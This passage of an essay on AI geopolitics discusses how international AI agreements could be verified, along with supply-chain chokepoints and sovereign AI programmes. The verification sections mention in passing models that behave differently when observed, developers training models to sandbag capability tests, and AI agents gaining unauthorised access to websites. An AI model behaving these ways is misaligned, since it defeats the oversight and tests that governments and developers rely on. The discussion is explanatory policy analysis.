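The left side is the reward a state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *R* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. The expected gain is 8, and the monitoring state needs a detection probability of at least a third. If attempts succeed twice as often, the expected gain rises to 18 and the required probability to 0.875. Rapid arming therefore requires close monitoring. This is a problem for AI agreements, because a state could start a prohibited training run on chips it already owns.

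Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, above which the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to exploit the other's weaknesses than to keep the agreement. If the maximum in the example were 0.6, the two states could reach an agreement in the slower case but not in the faster one.

In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is that inspectors would also see other secrets.

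Several historical cases fit this explanation. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because the Admiralty feared other countries would discover how low its stocks were. The naval powers did limit battleships, which their intelligence services could count without inspections. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because its government thought the United States would use them to overthrow it. American intelligence agencies were used to Iraqi concealment, so the lack of evidence did not persuade them that the programmes had ended.

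Iraq's fear had some basis, since the United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM, the United Nations body that ran the inspections. The same risk is a problem for the idea that middle powers could certify AI for the great powers, because a neutral inspector solves the trade-off only if both sides trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret.

The cases are less conclusive about why governments resist inspection. A government that wants to keep arming can cite security as a respectable reason to refuse inspectors. During the INF talks, the Soviet leadership came to believe that its military was objecting to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

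The trade-off also varies between states. Coe and Vaynman compare a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites to be inspected, with a closed country where the army owns them. The same inspection endangers more secrets in the closed country. Identical technology may therefore be harder to verify in one state than in another.

### Dual-use technology

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to technologies with both military and civilian uses. They ask how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart, which they call distinguishability (Jervis used the term for telling offence from defence). They also ask how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which they call integration. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and they learn more about other matters when a technology is highly integrated. Vaynman and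 Volpe examined 24 technologies and found a pattern:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: technology puts few obstacles in the way of agreements | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and weapons in space: almost no agreements |

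Nuclear inspections are a useful comparison for AI. The same enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. A large data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and an army at once, and military software may look just like civilian software. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to control military AI to fail. They suggest rules about what states do with AI, because others can observe the effects, though only after the harm has occurred.

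Their forecast is too pessimistic for some agreements. If states capped the number of chips or the size of training runs, inspectors would not have to tell military uses from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar great powers could similarly have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. That would have been easier to check but would have greatly disrupted civilian life. A cap on only the largest training runs would be less disruptive, although inspectors would still work close to everyone else's secrets.

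### From missiles to models

The INF Treaty shows how a good measurement can ease the trade-off. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. As Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts, inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons outside the canister, because the SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern from the SS-25's one. For a missile factory, American negotiators devised another sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Before that, the United States had proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, and then realised that it could not accept them at home.

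The neutron test worked because the banned missile gave off a different signal from the permitted one, the reading revealed little else, and the Soviet army could not turn an SS-25 into an SS-20 as soon as the inspectors left.

AI models meet none of these conditions. Two racks of identical chips may look the same and use similar amounts of power even if one runs a medical model and the other runs a model that plans drone attacks. An inspector could learn more from the weights, but could then also copy them. The operator can also replace one model with another within minutes. Even full access to the weights would not show for certain how a model will behave, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict behavior from weights, and some models behave differently when observed.

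An article in Help Net Security, a trade publication, concludes that AI has no signal comparable to the neutrons used in nuclear verification. This is true of models, but chips and electricity are physical, and the article suggests that verification could begin with them.

### What inspectors could check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to establish whether a state uses its declared compute as it claims, and whether it has any undeclared compute.

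According to Scher and Thiergart, governments could begin counting chips at once if they let inspectors visit data centres and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips, whereas a developer may be able to spread one training run over many sites. They think even sites with about 5,000 chips might need monitoring. By Epoch AI's estimates, the chips smuggled into China through 2025 could supply 58 to 320 sites, each with the computing power of 5,000 H100s.

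A chip could also help prove its location. A server in a known place sends it a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If someone extracts the key, another device near the server can answer while the chip is somewhere else, so this method needs chips that protect their keys better.

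Electricity use reveals the size of a data centre better than its purpose. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100 megawatts can run about 67,000 chips. Satellites can spot the substations and cooling equipment for a site that large, so a rival can estimate its size without permission. Power meters inside the building would show when the chips are busy. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that such readings could identify prohibited training if a well-resourced state tried to disguise it.

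Inspectors could check declared workloads through compute accounting. The operator keeps a record of every job, and the inspectors rerun a random sample on other machines to see whether the results match. If 1 percent of the records are false, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record. The inspectors then add up the hours they have accounted for and check whether the remaining hours would be enough for a violation.

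Even a small margin of error could hide a prohibited training run. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. An error of 5 percent leaves 360,000 of them unexplained, or more than a million over three months, which would be enough to hide a run that needs a million chip-hours. Repeating the jobs to check them also requires a data centre that both sides trust with their code. Baker and colleagues list detecting data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

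A simpler method is to restrict the connections between chips, which would require inspectors to check the cables but not the code. During training, chips continually exchange large updates to the weights, whereas a finished model mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

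People may notice and report activity that instruments miss. Suppose 50 employees know about a secret project and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will report it that year is about 64 percent. A government that picks loyal staff and threatens their families could greatly reduce this chance, so whistleblowing would probably work better in some countries than in others.

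| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Available now, given access | Misses chips that nobody declared |
| Location reports from chips | Needs more secure chips | A stolen key allows false reports |
| Power measurement | Partly available | Shows size better than purpose |
| Repeating declared workloads | Needs research and a trusted data centre | Small errors can add up to a hidden training run |
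| Slow external connections | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology | Unsuitable for sites that do permitted training |
| Security features in chips | Some versions are common | Rivals may not trust the manufacturer |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | Needs research, though some versions could fit existing chips | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
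| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available soonest | Depends on how loyal the staff are |

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, judge that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify that partners use pooled resources for a common goal. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even after five years. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the methods they studied need years of research.

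These assessments are not independent. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on that report and the paper by Baker and colleagues. The five years start only when governments begin a serious effort.

Money is probably a smaller obstacle than secrecy. Coe and Vaynman note that inspections usually cost very little compared with the arms they help to limit. New hardware would cost more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the example of security components that add 5 percent to the cost of a chip, or 10 percent if two rival blocs each insist on making their own set. For $100 billion of chips, that would be $5 billion or $10 billion.

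### Hardware that changes the distribution

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious of these proposals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that manufacturers seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. All data going to or from the chip would pass through this guarantee processor, which could sign statements about the chip's work and combine them with statements from thousands of other chips. A government could then prove that it had trained a model with fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number, the code or the weights. If anyone opened the enclosure, the device would erase the key it needs to sign statements.

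Like the neutron detector, the guarantee processor lets inspectors check one fact without learning the rest. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking training runs above a certain size. Several states would have to approve any change to the rules, and a chip that missed a regular update would stop working.

Aarne and Petrie discuss using such devices to preserve the balance of power. States could cap the compute each may use for training, and a leading state could be required to share its best models. Each bloc could also receive the power to disable much of the other's AI compute, in effect a mutual veto. These measures would change the distribution of capabilities, which verification is normally used only to monitor.

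For example, suppose the United States has nine times China's compute and its models get three times as much done with the same compute. The United States then does 27 times as much AI work as China. If it shared its models by letting China run them on sealed chips, the ratio would fall to 9 to 1. China could not copy or modify the weights, and the United States could not withdraw the models later, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

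A mutual veto would give China leverage but not parity. If China disabled 80 percent of American compute, the United States would fall from 9 units to 1.8. If the United States retaliated in kind, China would fall from 1 unit to 0.2. The ratio would again be 9 to 1, but the United States would have lost 7.2 units and China only 0.8. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to use such leverage to negotiate for a slower pace or a share of the technology, and they compare the arrangement to deterrence by threat of sabotage. An analyst who counts only the compute a government can mobilise would have to discount any that a rival could switch off.

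States remain in anarchy even under rules that none of them can change alone, because no higher authority could order a state to stay in the agreement. A state that makes its own chips could leave gradually by producing chips without the device, though the other states would have time to react.

Whether states would want to stay in an agreement depends on how much they value winning the race. In the model Petrie and colleagues use, an agreement is stable if a state that breaks it has at most a 75 percent chance of winning, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance. A rough calculation gives a similar limit. If the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, breaking it is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. If a government thinks winning is three times as good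 as the existing balance, breaking the agreement is worth about 2, and the agreement fails.

The technical problems are also serious:

- The enclosure has to withstand the best-equipped states. Engineers can check software by formal proof far more easily than a physical barrier, and a designer could hide a weakness in either.
- A single compromised device may be enough to extract a model. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one device in a thousand for detailed testing. This would have a 63 percent chance of sampling at least one device from a bad batch of 1,000, but only a 0.1 percent chance of sampling one particular bad device.
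- Limits on a model's abilities require tests that developers cannot cheat, and a developer can train a model to do badly on a test.
- A chip cannot tell whether someone looking for flaws in a computer system wants to repair them or exploit them.
- Chips that manufacturers have already sold lack the device, so states would have to register them, retrofit them or wait until they become obsolete.

Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible, but a very secure one could take several years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The two estimates are compatible if the early version is less secure, but a rival government might not accept it for the most important agreements.

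### Two worlds with the same compute

A thought experiment can show whether verifiability is structural. It compares two imaginary worlds in which the United States has 75 percent of AI compute, China has 10 percent, and other countries have the rest. In the first world, anyone can measure the size of a training run from outside without learning anything else. In the second, inspectors would have to read the code and the weights to measure it.

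The two worlds have the same structure by Waltz's definition, since both are anarchic and have the same distribution of capabilities. Yet Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that the two powers could agree to limit training in the clear world but probably not in the opaque one.

Waltz could reply that his theory is about broad tendencies, not particular treaties. In both worlds, each state has to look after itself, and China has reason to fear the American lead. That reply defends the theory but leaves open whether the two powers will race or hold back, which may be the most important thing to know about them.

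A structural theory therefore need not predict the same behaviour in both worlds. It only has to predict that the distribution of compute puts the same pressure on states in both. Verifiability then affects how states can respond to that pressure. It passes the test for a structural modifier because it changes the dangers that states in the same positions face, even when nobody's holdings change. However, closed states lose more from inspections than open ones, so in practice verifiability also depends partly on the states involved.

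Verifiability makes an agreement possible, but whether both sides want one still depends partly on the distribution of compute. With 7.5 times as much compute as China, the United States might prefer to race even if it could verify a limit perfectly.

The historical cases do not cleanly isolate the effect of verification capacity. Between the failed INF talks of 1980 to 1983 and the successful ones of 1985 to 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union remained the two superpowers while inspection methods improved. But Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power in 1985. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can itself make arms control possible, which would be a unit-level cause. The SALT I case has a different complication, because the Soviet nuclear arsenal largely caught up with the American one between 1964 and 1972.

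### The US-China dialogue

After a summit in September 2026, Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but they have so far announced no verification measures. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which give nearly identical terms, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections, limits on AI or any means of checking what the other side reports.

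In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This exchange could help prepare for verification, since the two governments would need to agree on tests before they could check each other's results. However, sharing testing methods does not reveal how any model performed.

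The incident channel needs further work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

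An incident channel fits Vaynman and Volpe's advice to focus on behaviour, because a break-in, unlike a secret training run, has a victim who may notice it. The channel is a relation between two governments, and it neither gives them better satellites nor makes AI easier to check. A government that receives a warning can search its own networks for signs of the incident. If no warning comes, it cannot tell whether nothing has happened or the other side has chosen not to report an incident.

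## Dependence and chokepoints as a rival definition of structure

Washington and Beijing deliberately created the incident channel that connects them. Their AI industries are also connected through suppliers, because both have relied on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan. Waltz leaves both kinds of connection out of structure. Theorists who include them see power distributed differently. In their view, the Netherlands, with only 18 million people, can have power because it controls machines that neither superpower can quickly replace.

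### Strange's structural power

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, distinguished two kinds of power in *States and Markets* (1988). Relational power is power over outcomes, as in Dahl's definition. Structural power is the ability to shape the conditions under which other states, companies and even scientists must operate. An actor with structural power may not need to pressure anyone, because others' options are already limited.

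Susan Strange thought structural power came from control over security, production, finance, and knowledge. An actor controls security if it can offer others protection or withhold it, and production if it decides what people make, how, and for whom. It controls finance if it controls credit, and knowledge if it decides who can acquire it or pass it on, and on what terms.

This differs from a distribution of capabilities because a country's control may not match what it holds. Two countries may have equally large banks, but if traders everywhere borrow in one country's currency, only that country's central bank can make credit scarcer for all of them. In the 1980s Strange used this reasoning against the claim that the United States was in decline. She argued that analysts should count the output American companies directed anywhere in the world, not just output on American soil.

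In AI, the United States is strong in finance, since private investors spend far more there than in China. Its labs also have some control over knowledge, since they decide which questions their models will answer for users abroad. But no unit exists for measuring how far an actor shapes the conditions others face. If an analyst infers structural power from the fact that others conform, that power cannot then explain why they conform, which is the objection Waltz made to Dahl.

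### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers a narrower theory that is easier to test. It describes the world economy as networks that carry money, goods and information, in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state weaponizes interdependence when it uses its political authority over a hub to coerce others. It can gather information from what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or cut an adversary off from the network (the chokepoint effect).

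The state also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator cooperate. The United States and its allies could get information from SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments, and make it exclude other countries. On the internet, the US government could make American companies hand over data but had no legal means to make them shut other countries out. Farrell and Newman use this contrast to show that network power is more than market size or military strength.

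Patterns of dependence can differ even when the distribution of capabilities is the same. Suppose five states have identical capabilities. If each trades directly with all the others, none can block trade between two others. If four of them can reach each other only through the fifth, the fifth can watch or block trade between any two of the others.

Waltz excludes a single trade link from structure because it is a relation between particular states. But the pattern of all the links stays the same when two states swap places, just as a distribution of capabilities does. Farrell and Newman move from relations to their pattern much as Waltz moves from capabilities to their distribution. They can therefore reasonably claim to describe something structural, though not structure as Waltz defined it.

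Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that global networks have several hubs and that lopsided dependence tends to fade as gaps in the network fill. Farrell and Newman reply that networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs and that the resulting imbalances last. Both tendencies are visible in cloud computing, where a few companies dominate but some of them are now Chinese.

### Chokepoints in the AI supply chain

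Making an AI chip takes many steps, and different companies dominate different steps. Engineers design the chip with specialised software. Factories print its finest circuits with lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it running. Rare earths, a group of metals, go into the magnets in chipmaking machines, hard drives and cooling fans.

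Most of the chips end up in large data centres, many owned by cloud companies that rent out computing power. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, put the three largest American companies' share of this market at roughly 70 percent, while Duffy, in *America’s Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*, puts it at nearly two-thirds. The market analysts TrendForce and Counterpoint Research have published estimates for design software and memory, and the International Energy Agency has published one for rare earths.

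| Step | Main suppliers | Governments with most authority over them |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, about three-quarters of sales in 2024 | United States, Germany |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, more than half of the world's AI compute | United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML, all machines on the market | Netherlands, United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, almost all leading AI chips | Taiwan |
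| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 62 percent, Micron 21 and Samsung 17 in mid-2025 | South Korea, United States |
| Rare-earth refining | Chinese companies, about 91 percent in 2024 | China |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, about two-thirds | United States |

A supplier with a large market share is a chokepoint only if customers cannot replace it in time and a government can control whom the supplier serves.

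### Two chokepoints in use

The United States has used the lithography chokepoint even though the machines are Dutch. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, but it let the licence lapse in 2019 after American lobbying, and ASML has never delivered one there. The United States also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next three years (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*).

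Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to print fine circuits in several passes on older equipment, which raises costs and ruins more chips. This is partly why Huawei produces little AI compute. China was already behind in chipmaking before 2019, so the controls do not account for the whole gap. Egan quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was not a problem for his company but the ban on advanced chips was. The controls also encouraged smuggling and gave China more reason to build its own industry, for which its state chip fund has raised close to $100 billion.

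China used its hold on rare earths in April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, by requiring export licences for seven of them and for the magnets that contain them. In May its magnet exports were about 74 percent lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it ran short of magnets. Washington responded by restricting exports of chip design software and other goods. In June the two governments reached a deal under which China resumed approving licences and the United States lifted the software restrictions. *The Weaponized World Economy* (Farrell and Newman 2025) describes the deal as "a silent shifting of gears" in the world economy.

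The Chinese controls worked within weeks, while the American ones have taken years to show their full effect. A car factory needs new magnets every day, but a data centre can keep using the chips it has, so an embargo mainly prevents it from growing.

### Who has sovereignty over compute

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú, 2025) examines who controls the data centres at the end of the supply chain. It considers which country a data centre is in and the nationality of both the company that owns it and the company that supplied its chips. It covers nine American, Chinese and European cloud providers that together hold about 70 percent of the world market.

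ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a count of cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of the 225 regions counted, 132 had AI chips, and these were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training, and nine had only chips suited to running finished models. An earlier study, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), calls these two groups the Compute North and the Compute South, respectively. Countries with no AI chips in cloud regions, the great majority, are Compute Deserts.

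The 132 regions are fairly spread out by location. The United States had 26, China 22 and the European Union 27, so the two superpowers together hosted only 36 percent. Ownership is far more concentrated. The New York Times reported from the same data that American companies operated 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so companies from the two superpowers operated 95 percent. The American share is higher still when measured by chip supplier, because most of the chips came from Nvidia, though nearly all of those were made in Taiwan.

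The count treats a region with a few thousand chips the same as one with several hundred thousand. This is why the European Union appears level with the United States, which has far more AI compute. The census also leaves out smaller cloud companies and the data centres that governments and labs run for themselves. It shows whose permission a customer needs to use a public cloud, but not how much compute each state has.

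The most relevant criterion depends on the threat. Location matters if a government wants to keep its hospitals' data within reach of its own courts. Ownership matters if the threat is a foreign order to hand over data or stop service. The US Cloud Act of 2018, for example, can require American companies to provide data they store abroad. The chip supplier's nationality matters most when a country wants to expand or replace its machines.

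Lehdonvirta and colleagues also studied why countries host one superpower's data centres rather than the other's, using an October 2023 census of six American and Chinese providers. Countries that imported more from a superpower hosted more of its companies' infrastructure. Countries with a history of conflict with a superpower were much less likely to host its providers, after allowing for trade. The researchers conclude that governments choose their suppliers strategically and have more freedom when there are two sets of hubs. This is plausible, but the census would look the same if cloud companies avoided countries that had been in conflict with their home government.

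### Sovereign AI as a response

In June 2026, the Trump administration used its power over exports to keep Anthropic's Fable 5 from foreigners, as Douthat describes in *Algorithmic war*. This gave governments a reason to worry about ownership, because it showed that Washington could deny access to an AI model in a way that Farrell and Newman had thought impossible for the internet. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch". An article in Lawfare (2026) had already described many national AI programmes as a hedge against Washington changing the rules.

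CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) tracks such programmes outside the United States and China. A project qualifies if a government supports it materially, treats domestic AI as a strategic asset and invests in infrastructure, models or data. The August update, *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), counts 184 projects in 67 countries, including 41 that began in the first half of the year. Investment is far more concentrated than the projects are, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

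Most of these projects replace one form of dependence with another. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for at least 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, for example, keeps government data in the emirate but runs on Oracle's cloud platform and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips.

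The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August, but this is weak evidence of independence. Spain's planned 1HealthAI supercomputer lists only Spanish and European partners, and its sponsors have not said whose chips it will use.

Independence is easier to achieve in models than in chips. About 40 percent of the sovereign model projects train a model from scratch, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign ones. In South Korea, a group led by SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters and published it for anyone to use, so no foreign government can withdraw it. But the group used up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, so it would still need foreign hardware to train a much larger successor. Other countries settle for less capable models that meet a particular need. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss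 model, and found that it translated confidential documents better than a Meta model.

Whether such a country counts as sovereign depends on the definition. CNAS finds that most governments want to be able to run, modify and govern a model at home. Tugendhat and Ahlberg, in *The Two Empires of AI*, also require the ability to design and train highly capable systems. They think power is concentrating in the United States and China.

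### Empires of AI

The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral candidate Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt took the idea of dependence furthest in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. They argued that the United States and China have built a new type of empire, according to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026). Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) contains a Chinese translation of much of the essay.

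They argue that from the 1970s to the 2010s, companies could copy software at almost no cost and run it on cheap chips, but that progress in AI again depends on scarce energy, minerals, chips and capital. As a result, a few companies in two countries control the best models. Everyone else uses models they cannot inspect, through services whose owners can change the price or end access overnight. Poorer countries supply minerals and low-paid workers who label training data, then buy the finished product at a higher price.

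The authors compare this with the British Empire, whose power they attribute less to territory than to control of coaling stations, sea lanes, telegraph cables and London finance. This argument is close to Farrell and Newman's, but the authors' claim that the two empires rule over knowledge itself is closer to Strange's.

The word "empire" is too strong, however. The essay defines an empire as rule over distant peoples without their clear consent, in which the centre commands and the periphery obeys. Washington can withhold a model from a German company, but it cannot tax Germans or appoint their officials. The cloud census also suggests that countries can gain leverage over one centre by threatening to turn to the other. The Netherlands and Taiwan fit poorly into the division between centre and periphery, because both centres have relied on them.

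The paper's forecast of how the empires might fail depends more on capabilities than on networks. It argues that a great power can have only two of technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than on defence. The paper suggests that the contest may be won by the country that can afford it rather than the one that reaches AGI first.

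### The Netherlands and Taiwan

If structure consisted of positions in networks, the Netherlands and Taiwan would be among the most powerful actors in AI. Each controls a step in the chip supply chain that nobody else can perform at the same level, but neither could put up a serious fight against a great power on its own.

The Dutch government can stop ASML's exports, but the American and German governments could also stop production, because ASML's EUV machines contain light sources from California and mirrors from Germany. The Dutch decision in 2019 to block EUV sales to China followed American lobbying. The Netherlands can easily block exports only when the United States agrees, and it would have found it hard to allow the sales against sustained American opposition.

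The Netherlands is also exposed to retaliation. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government issued an order that gave it control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China, carmakers ran short, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

Taiwan has used its position in chipmaking against companies and weaker countries. In June 2025 it put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its export control list. That September it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa during a diplomatic dispute, then suspended them within days. It could hardly cut off the United States, which is its most important customer and supplies its weapons. Washington is meanwhile reducing its dependence on Taiwan by pressing for more chip production on American soil, and TSMC has promised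 to invest $165 billion in Arizona.

These cases support Farrell and Newman's claim that a position in a network can matter independently of size. They also show that a state may hold a chokepoint without being free to use it. That freedom depends on the state's ability to withstand retaliation and to protect itself without its customers' help, both of which are capabilities in Waltz's sense. The Netherlands should not be counted as a pole, but its small share of compute does not explain why both superpowers care what its government licenses.

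### Whether dependence reduces to capability

Waltz himself gave much of the likely reply to defining structure by dependence in *The Myth of National Interdependence* (1970). He argued that talk of interdependence obscures inequality among states, because strong states depend less on others and can more easily withstand breaking ties. On this view, a great power in a crisis would draw on its stockpiles, find substitutes or use force. Dependence would then be a weakness in capability, and the distribution of capabilities would already include it.

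The strength of this reply depends on time. Suppose a state has stocks that last *s* months, needs *t* months to replace its supplier and faces a crisis of *c* months. It goes without the product for the shorter of *t* and *c*, minus *s*, or not at all if that is negative. If it has two months of magnets in stock, needs five years to build refineries and faces a six-month crisis, it goes without magnets for four months. A six-month stockpile would protect it in that crisis as well as its own refineries would.

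Access to models and cloud services cannot be stockpiled. When one Amazon data centre in Virginia failed briefly in December 2021, banking apps stopped responding and work in warehouses halted. A company that loses access to a model may be able to switch to an open one within days, but moving a government's records and software to another cloud can take years.

Rare earths and lithography take longer to replace. After China disrupted exports to Japan in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. China has been trying to build its own EUV lithography machines since at least 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not made working chips, and that the government was aiming for working chips by 2028. China is one of the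 two strongest states in the world, so a lack of general capability does not explain the delay.

A halt to chip production in Taiwan would slow the growth of compute before it affected existing stocks. Suppose TSMC's factories stop for a year when the United States has 7.5 times China's compute. If the United States adds none that year and China's own factories add half of its present stock, the American lead would shrink to 5 to 1, although American data centres would keep working. Seizing TSMC's factories would not restore production, because a conqueror would still need foreign machines, parts and engineers.

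Waltz's reply is therefore persuasive over several decades, when a great power can replace most suppliers, and in short crises, when it can rely on stockpiles. Between these two timescales, for perhaps five to fifteen years in lithography, two states with the same capabilities can face very different dangers because one controls a supplier the other needs. Much of the expected competition over advanced AI falls within that period, so an analyst should describe the distribution of capabilities, which states depend on which suppliers, and how long each dependence is likely to last.

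A chokepoint also loses value with use, because using it gives the target a reason to find a substitute. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Henry Farrell surmises that American officials accepted this loss because they thought AI might soon improve itself, and that leverage over China would hardly matter if the United States built such a system first. If China can make its own advanced chips before that happens, the United States will have given up much of its leverage for a temporary lead.

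## Whether the distribution of AI capability explains what states do

If American officials gave up leverage over China because they expected AI to improve itself soon, they acted on a belief about technology as well as on the distribution of chips. Waltz, by contrast, explained what states do by their position relative to other states. If he was right, we should be able to predict roughly what governments will do about AI from the distribution of AI capability, whatever they believe. The events of 2025 and 2026 allow a first, short test of this prediction.

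### What Waltz would expect

Waltz held that states balance against power by building up their own strength or finding allies, so that nobody can dominate them. The alternative is bandwagoning, or joining the stronger side. Donnelly (2000), in *System, structure, and balance of power*, singles out Waltz's claims that states under anarchy balance rather than bandwagon and that bipolar systems are more stable than multipolar ones. Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* also predicts that rivals will copy the military innovations of the most capable state, because those that don't will fall behind.

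In 2000 Waltz called unipolarity the least durable configuration, because weaker states distrust a power that nobody can check and a dominant power tends to take on too much. He expected a new balance to form but thought theory could not predict when.

| Expectation | If the United States is the only AI pole | If the United States and China are both poles |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Other states build up or combine against the United States | Each pole balances the other, mainly by its own efforts |
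| Imitation | Other states copy the leader | The two poles come to resemble each other |
| Self-reliance | Other states try to end their dependence on the leader | Each pole tries to manage without the other |
| Stability | The leader overreaches and challengers emerge | Two rivals watch each other closely and miscalculate less |

Waltz ranked states by all their capabilities, so applying his expectations to AI alone stretches the theory. The expectations for one AI pole and for two also overlap. In both cases China should balance against the United States, so its conduct cannot show how many poles there are.

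### China

China has done much of what Waltz would expect, with a state fund for chipmaking, a prototype EUV machine and AI chips from Huawei. American export controls cannot fully explain this, because China set up the fund in 2014, five years before the Netherlands let ASML's export licence lapse.

A commercial explanation fits that date too. For much of the past decade China spent more on imported chips than on imported oil, which would give any government a reason to want a domestic industry. The two explanations predict different policies when the best chip for a company is foreign and available. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The companies wanted the chip for business reasons, so in this case the government put self-reliance ahead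 of their profits. But Chinese companies still rent many Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests that Beijing tolerates dependence when its labs need the compute.

Imitation is harder to attribute to structure. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, calls China an aggressive fast follower whose labs trail American ones by months at a fraction of the cost. Distillation is the most literal form of this imitation. But copying is cheaper than inventing, and labs in the same country copy each other even though no balance of power compels them to.

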